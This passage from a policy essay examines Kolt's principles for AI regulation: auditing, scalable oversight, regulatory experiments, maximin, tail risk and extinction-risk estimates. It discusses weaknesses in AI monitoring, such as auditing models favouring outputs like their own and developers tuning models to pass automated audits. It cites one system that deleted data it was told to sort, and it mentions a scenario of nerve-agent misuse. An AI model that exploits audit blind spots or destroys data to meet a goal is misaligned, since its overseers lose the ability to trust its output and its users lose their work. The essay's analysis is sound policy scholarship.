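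Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because an AI company that can choose its auditor may prefer one that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid them for ratings, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

Hadfield proposes that public authorities oversee the private regulators. That works well where failures are frequent, because a careless auditor's clients will soon have more accidents than other companies. When a catastrophe might happen once in fifty years, a careless auditor can look as good as a careful one for decades. The government would probably have to assign auditors to companies, or test the auditors by giving them systems with known faults. Without one of these checks, or something similar, competing auditors could easily be worse than a single public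 one.

### Scalability

Regulation is scalable if it keeps working as AI systems become more numerous and complex. Kolt doubts that human oversight can scale this way, although both the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the EU's draft AI Act relied on it. The adopted Act still requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this requirement along with other duties.

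If a system makes a million decisions a day and a human reviewer needs one minute for each, checking them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Kolt adds that the cost of this review could fall on those who benefit most from AI. People who cannot afford a lawyer might be able to afford an automated legal service, but not one that pays a lawyer to check every answer.

This criticism is somewhat too broad. The draft Act required high-risk systems to be built so that people could oversee them effectively, which is less demanding than requiring a person to approve every decision. In the example, twenty-one reviewers could check a random 1 per cent of the decisions, which would quickly reveal a common error but probably miss a very rare one.

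Kolt wants governments to invest in automated auditing. He agrees with Hadfield that regulating AI will take about as much AI as the regulated companies use, or more. He also accepts that some automated methods will fail or backfire.

AI audits could fail badly if the auditing AI shares the flaws of the system it audits. Suppose a model often writes code with a certain security hole because such code was common in its training data. An auditor trained on the same data may miss the hole, and its approval will make people trust the code more. Repeating the audit would not help. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and rate it more favourably, so an auditor may err towards leniency when it judges a model like itself.

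This could get worse if developers adjust each new model until it passes the automated audit, because they may select for faults that the audit cannot detect. Kolt and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that using AI to evaluate other AI could produce harmful self-reinforcing processes. They still think automated oversight may become necessary, because manual checks cannot cover a tool that thousands of institutions use at once.

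People are unreliable overseers too, so the choice is between imperfect methods. A sensible arrangement might use auditors built by different organisations on different data. People would then review the cases on which the auditors disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because auditors with the same blind spot will agree on cases they both get wrong.

### Experimentation

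The White House's blueprint, NIST's framework and the EU's draft AI Act all gave priority to transparency. Kolt points out that transparency might turn out to be technically impossible, or of little use where the stakes are high. His broader complaint is that the proposals would entrench untested methods and had no procedure for trying others. He wants regulators to test their rules much as scientists test drugs, and he gives an example:

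1. Policymakers are disappointed with the existing system for reporting AI safety incidents. They offer rewards to technologists and members of the public who find vulnerabilities in high-risk AI systems.
2. They compare the quality and quantity of the information this produces with what the existing system produces.
3. They randomly assign the participants to groups that receive different rewards, to learn which rewards bring in the most important information.
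4. If the scheme looks useful, they deliberately plant vulnerabilities in several high-risk systems and see whether anyone finds them.

The random assignment of rewards is the most rigorous part, since a large difference between the groups probably comes from the reward itself. The comparison with existing reporting is weaker, because the bounties may attract different people or concern different systems.

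The planted flaws let regulators estimate how many flaws everyone has missed, which ordinary reports cannot do. Suppose regulators plant twenty flaws and participants find fifteen of them, along with thirty genuine ones. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the genuine ones, participants are finding about three-quarters of all flaws, so there are probably about forty genuine flaws, of which ten remain undiscovered. But regulators can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, so the estimate is of little use for kinds they haven't imagined. It would also be safer to plant the flaws in copies of the systems, since a real attacker might find one first.

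Matthew Wansley generally favours regulatory experiments in his 2016 article *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, but he warns that randomised experiments on catastrophic risks may be infeasible or unethical. He adds that some risks stay hidden for decades, too long to wait for a result. Kolt quotes this warning in a footnote but does not answer it.

Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a certain rule would halve that chance. By a rough calculation using the usual statistical standards, a trial to detect that effect would need about 4,700 combined years of observation from countries with the rule and as many from countries without it. Even if every country took part, the trial would last nearly fifty years, and about seventy catastrophes would be expected during it.

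The bounty scheme avoids this problem because regulators can judge it by how many flaws people find, without waiting for a disaster. They then have to assume that finding more flaws makes a catastrophe less likely. That is plausible for the aviation attack, which begins with a software vulnerability, but much less so for slow political polarisation, where there may be no single flaw to find. Experiments can therefore show which reporting scheme or audit works best, but they cannot directly show that any of them prevents a black swan.

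### The response from legal scholars

Arbel, Tokson and Lin cite Kolt's article for a point about the commercial value of being first among competitors. The citation supports his account of the problem but does not test his principles. Two other legal scholars have made arguments that bear more directly on the principles, although neither was replying to Kolt.

Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), which Kolt cites several times, examines what happens when lawmakers treat the harms of AI as risks to measure and reduce. Kaminski thinks risk regulation may fit AI well enough, and arguably suits precautions against large catastrophes, but she warns that it works best on harms that regulators can quantify and may overlook others. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could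 not quantify the risk. An aviation regulator that followed the same practice would ignore the attack Kolt describes.

Kaminski also argues that under risk regulation, regulators usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether it should be used at all. This criticism applies to much of Kolt's toolkit, since audits, bounties and reports help find and repair faults in systems that somebody has already decided to build. Regulators could use the same information to ban a system, but Kolt does not explain in his first four principles when they should.

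Her point about lawsuits suggests that they would be a useful addition to Kolt's plan. Risk regulation often provides no compensation, and without lawsuits regulators also lose feedback, because each new case can show them where a rule has failed. Money cannot repair a catastrophe, as Kolt says, but lawsuits over smaller failures could reveal a dangerous fault before it causes one.

Kaminski supports adaptive regulation, which regulators revise as they learn, but warns that it can lead to capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Kolt's principles increase this danger because they call for frequent revision based partly on what companies report. People who propose rules can also be close to the companies those rules would cover. Kolt, for example, worked on the 2024 reporting proposal at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report. That is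 a good reason to want government testing and whistleblowers as well, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rejects any attempt to prepare the law for new technology. He argues that people repeatedly marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it badly. After passenger elevators spread, courts handled accidents with the ordinary rules of negligence, but legislatures added detailed statutes. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed elevator attendants, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The example is less one-sided than Dickinson suggests, since his own footnotes mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors.

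Dickinson's main argument, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that lawmakers can never collect the scattered, often unspoken knowledge they would need to regulate a fast-changing technology well. They therefore turn to the largest companies for advice and end up with rules that suit those companies. His example is California's 2018 privacy law, which the legislature rushed through to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying partly on language from industry lobbyists. Such laws are also hard to update once passed.

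Kolt shares the worry about rigid rules but concludes that regulators should learn and revise their rules more often. Dickinson would instead rely mostly on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. He shows fairly convincingly that these rules can handle defamation by a chatbot or a crash involving a self-driving car. If nobody can prove whose fault a crash was, courts could hold manufacturers liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

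These examples all involve an identifiable victim and a loss that somebody can pay for. Judges also need a steady supply of cases to refine a rule, and elevators and cars supply them. An attack that disables a country's aviation system might produce a single case, after the damage is done and with no defendant rich enough to pay. Dickinson's defence of the common law is therefore weakest for the harms that concern Kolt most. Dickinson's warnings about ignorance and capture still apply to these harms, because a regulator does not become better informed or more independent when the potential damage is greater.

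Kolt's work on complexity theory, the study of systems whose parts interact in unpredictable ways, partly addresses the problem of ignorance. Kolt and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, because the case for intervening can weaken with time. Closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If an outbreak doubles every week, a government that waits four weeks for better data faces sixteen times as many cases. Likewise, regulators might tighten a safety standard before final test results arrive if interim tests reveal a dangerous ability.

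This is a clearer answer to the Collingridge dilemma than the 2023 principles were, because it sets out what regulators should do while they still don't know a technology's effects. It depends on whether they can recognise which harms will spread like an epidemic. Kolt and his co-authors suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power grids or financial markets, but leave the exact thresholds to future work.

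## How much weight to give the worst case

Under Kolt's fifth principle, cost-benefit analysis of AI rules "should place greater weight on worst-case outcomes". The other four principles are expensive to follow because they involve government testing, audits and overlapping safeguards, and strict rules can also hold back useful research. Kolt cites a study that found the EU's data protection law significantly reduced the number of apps on Google Play. Policymakers therefore have to decide how much to give up for protection against a disaster that may never happen.

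### How Kolt reaches the principle

Cost-benefit analysis means choosing a rule by comparing its expected benefits with its expected costs. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This works well for seat belts because there are many crashes to count. Kolt argues that it fails for AI because nobody can quantify the most significant benefits and costs of regulation in advance.

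One alternative is the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict a possibly dangerous activity before anyone has proved the danger. Kolt takes this to mean putting safety above everything else, and objects that it ignores what people lose by going without a technology. Restrictions can also cause harm. Some pandemic lockdowns reduced access to healthcare, and heavy restrictions on AI could slow the development of tools that make it safer.

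This objection works only against strong versions of the principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts that weak versions are sensible. His example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, governments can still weigh the losses that worry Kolt. Kolt's own principle is fairly close to this one.

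Kolt prefers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He takes it from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive in four situations. The first is when the worst case is fairly likely, and the second is when it is very unlikely but bad enough to matter anyway. In both, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst case. The third is when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Kolt relies on the fourth, Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities.

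Kolt reports that Sunstein considers maximin "vital" in some scenarios. That is stronger than Sunstein's own summary, where he writes that the rule "may make sense" under Knightian uncertainty. The fifth principle is only to give the worst case "greater weight", which is much less demanding than maximin.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government must choose between light and strict rules for AI. All the figures here are invented. Light rules yield 100 in a normal year and −1,000 in a catastrophe. Strict rules yield 90 in a normal year and −50 in a catastrophe, because they limit the damage. The chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is the same under both.

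The expected value of light rules is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and that of strict rules is 90(1 − *p*) − 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 1.04 per cent. Light rules have the higher expected value below that probability, and strict rules above it. Maximin favours strict rules whatever the probability, because their worst outcome is −50 rather than −1,000.

Now suppose strict rules are so burdensome that they yield only 1 in a normal year. The threshold rises to about 9.4 per cent, so a government that weighed this burden would want much stronger evidence of danger before adopting them. A government following maximin would still choose strict rules, even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion, because maximin ignores what happens in normal years.

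Strict rules might also lead to a loss of 1,000, for example by delaying a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. A government that knew the probabilities could still choose between them, since strict rules might make the catastrophe much less likely.

"Greater weight" could mean multiplying the catastrophic results by some number before adding up all the results. The table shows how likely a catastrophe must be before strict rules become the better choice.

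| Weight on the catastrophic result | Strict rules yield 90 normally | Strict rules yield 1 normally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary expected value) | 1.04% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.52% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| Maximin | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

Kolt gives no figure for the weight, and weights of 2 and 10 can lead to opposite decisions. A regulator could follow the principle by lowering the threshold slightly or by banning almost everything.

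A deeper problem is that the principle still requires regulators to judge, however roughly, how likely a catastrophe is. A weight has to multiply a probability, and Kolt turned to maximin because there were no reliable probabilities. If a regulator without one instead counts the worst case for 5 per cent of the decision and the normal case for 95 per cent, the result is the same as if it believed that a catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance.

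### When maximin makes sense

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines maximin more closely and applies it to AI. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suited cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threatened disaster must be realistic.

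The first version of the example comes close to meeting them, because strict rules mean losing 10 in a normal year but saving 950 in a catastrophe. The second version does not, because few people would be indifferent to losing 99 out of 100.

Sunstein argues that real policy problems seldom meet the condition about gains. He thinks eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology could, compared with a ban, produce net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb that loss should probably allow it.

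Maximin is also a poor guide for setting a whole budget. A society might face a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still very serious hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

Some economists reject maximin, arguing that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow it. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities to ignore, and under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none. But he concedes that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can more often place a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent, and may be able to act on the range alone. For example, a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million is worth adopting if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million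 and $5 billion. In the earlier example of strict and light rules, a range of 2 to 5 per cent would settle the first choice in favour of strict rules and the second in favour of light ones.

Sunstein also warns about lost "miracles", extremely good outcomes that a restriction might prevent. If two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, it may be reasonable to choose that one. This matters for AI because the same system might help to cure diseases or to design weapons. Even so, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent. He accepts that society may take too many precautions as a result.

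Regulators cannot use maximin to compare worst cases that nobody has described, so it doesn't help with the "unknown unknowns" that Kolt expects to be the largest effects of AI regulation. It can guide decisions about foreseeable harms, such as an AI-assisted attack on aviation.

### Weitzman and the weight of extreme outcomes

Some economists have argued that extreme outcomes can dominate even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the outcomes would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000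 and so on, and the total would never reach $12 million. A distribution in which probability falls slowly, as in the first case, has a "fat tail".

Kolt cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, whose 2009 article *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* examined an extreme version of this idea. A society cannot lose more money than it has, so Weitzman measured welfare instead. In his model, each further loss reduces welfare more as people become poorer, and this effect grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Scientists also have too little data to rule out extreme warming, which gives the distribution of possible losses a fat tail. Together these assumptions make the expected benefit of protecting future consumption infinite, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate.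 An analyst can make the answer finite by capping the possible loss, but nobody knows where to set the cap, and the answer depends heavily on it.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, gave the main reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He argued that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If the harm from losing everything is very large but finite, or if the probabilities of ever larger losses fall quickly enough, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. Weitzman's assumptions also imply that people would give up almost all their income to remove a tiny chance of extinction from any cause, and nobody behaves like that.

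Nordhaus's reply shows that the worst case need not always decide the matter. Weitzman's practical warning still holds, because a cost-benefit analysis that omits the most extreme outcomes may omit most of the expected loss. For AI, nobody has the data to show whether the tail is fat. If it is, and both light and strict rules leave some chance of an unlimited loss, expected value would not help to choose between them, just as maximin did not in the last version of the example.

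### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

Any rule less cautious than maximin needs at least a rough probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no one can supply one for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The only remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

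Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. In the first version of the invented example, the expert's figure would favour strict rules and the specialist's light ones. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

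Policymakers also cannot tell from forecasters' past results whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent confident that the first would score better. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record on everyday questions.

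They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They compare the reasoning behind such restrictions to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Matthew Tokson, who also co-wrote *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, replied in the legal publication *Lawfare* with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this standard would invalidate a large share of existing law. He considers AI a prime example of a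 technology that calls for maximin, because most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Tokson also thinks a rough estimate is possible. He divides the path to extinction into three steps and looks for precedents for each:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than humans in general. AI already exceeds human ability in games such as chess and Go.
2. The AI's goals conflict with human interests. One system, told to sort data quickly, simply deleted the data.
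3. Humanity dies out as a result. Invasive species have driven native ones to extinction.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate for the whole path. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the estimate can still be imprecise. If each of three steps has a probability between 10 and 50 per cent, the probability of the whole path is between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent. The precedents are also much stronger evidence that each step is possible than of how likely it is.

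Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, but his survey evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent. In a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the share who did so was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it needs as much support as the forecasts they reject.

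Their criticism weakens Kolt's case less than it weakens arguments that rely on extinction estimates. Most of his examples are smaller disasters, such as attacks on infrastructure, for which past cyberattacks offer at least some guidance. The measures that both sides could accept also overlap with his other principles. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would be useful at almost any level of risk, whereas a ban on training larger models is hard to justify without some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

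### Scenarios priced by insurers

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a way to produce better estimates. They cite Kolt on the importance of black swans and are especially concerned about what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

Their model is an American exercise on terrorism insurance. It asks insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gives the time, the wind speed and the area of contamination. The insurers then estimate their losses. For AI, the procedure would have four steps:

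1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates based on real events and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes a new scenario and repeats the process.

If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who does not use scenarios notices such a risk only with probability π, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. In an invented example, a catastrophe happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of such risks underestimates that loss by $150 million on average, and also underestimates how widely losses could vary. If analysts gradually learn about the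 risks even without scenarios, the scenarios help most at the start.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process can calm people as well as alarm them. Because the underwriters did not write the story, they can decide that a frightening scenario is extremely unlikely. But the paper also shows that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one exaggerated scenario could push the total estimate past the point at which a regulator bans the technology. An analyst who had never heard of the scenario would then make a more accurate estimate.

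The finding that analysts without scenarios underestimate risk largely follows from the model's assumptions, because the model measures their error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. The terrorism exercise, in which insurers mainly estimate losses, is good evidence that they can do so for an imagined disaster, but not that they can estimate how likely the disaster is, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

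The scenarios could be useful even if the probabilities turned out worthless. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for cheap toxic molecules, makes a nerve agent in a laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. Each step suggests a safeguard, such as an alert when someone requests such molecules, or closer checks on laboratory supplies. Publishing the scenarios carries a risk, since attackers can read them too.

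The proposal does not supply the figure missing from Kolt's paper. Its model assumes a policymaker who gives the worst case no extra weight, and it leaves out the benefits of AI. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that one imagined end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest possible rules. The model is designed to exclude gradual changes in risk, so it would not capture the slow damage to institutions that Kolt calls systemic risk.

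### Circular A-4

American agencies follow a method of cost-benefit analysis set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB allowed an agency facing severe scientific uncertainty to describe several scenarios without saying how likely each one was. It also suggested postponing a decision while researchers collected more data, but noted that delay has costs.

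Kolt cites the draft revision of Circular A-4 that OMB published in April 2023 for bringing "catastrophic" risks into cost-benefit analysis. OMB finalized the new circular on 9 November 2023 and rescinded the 2003 version (OMB 2023). The new guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

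President Trump's deregulation order of 31 January 2025 (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one, which OMB did in February. The order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify ten existing ones for repeal. The draft that Kolt cited therefore does not reflect American practice in late 2026.

The 2003 circular still gives an agency one way to account for a possible catastrophe without inventing a probability. It recommends a threshold analysis, which works out how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. An agency facing the first choice in the invented example could report that strict rules are worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above about 1 per cent. Officials would then have to say publicly whether they believed the chance was that high.
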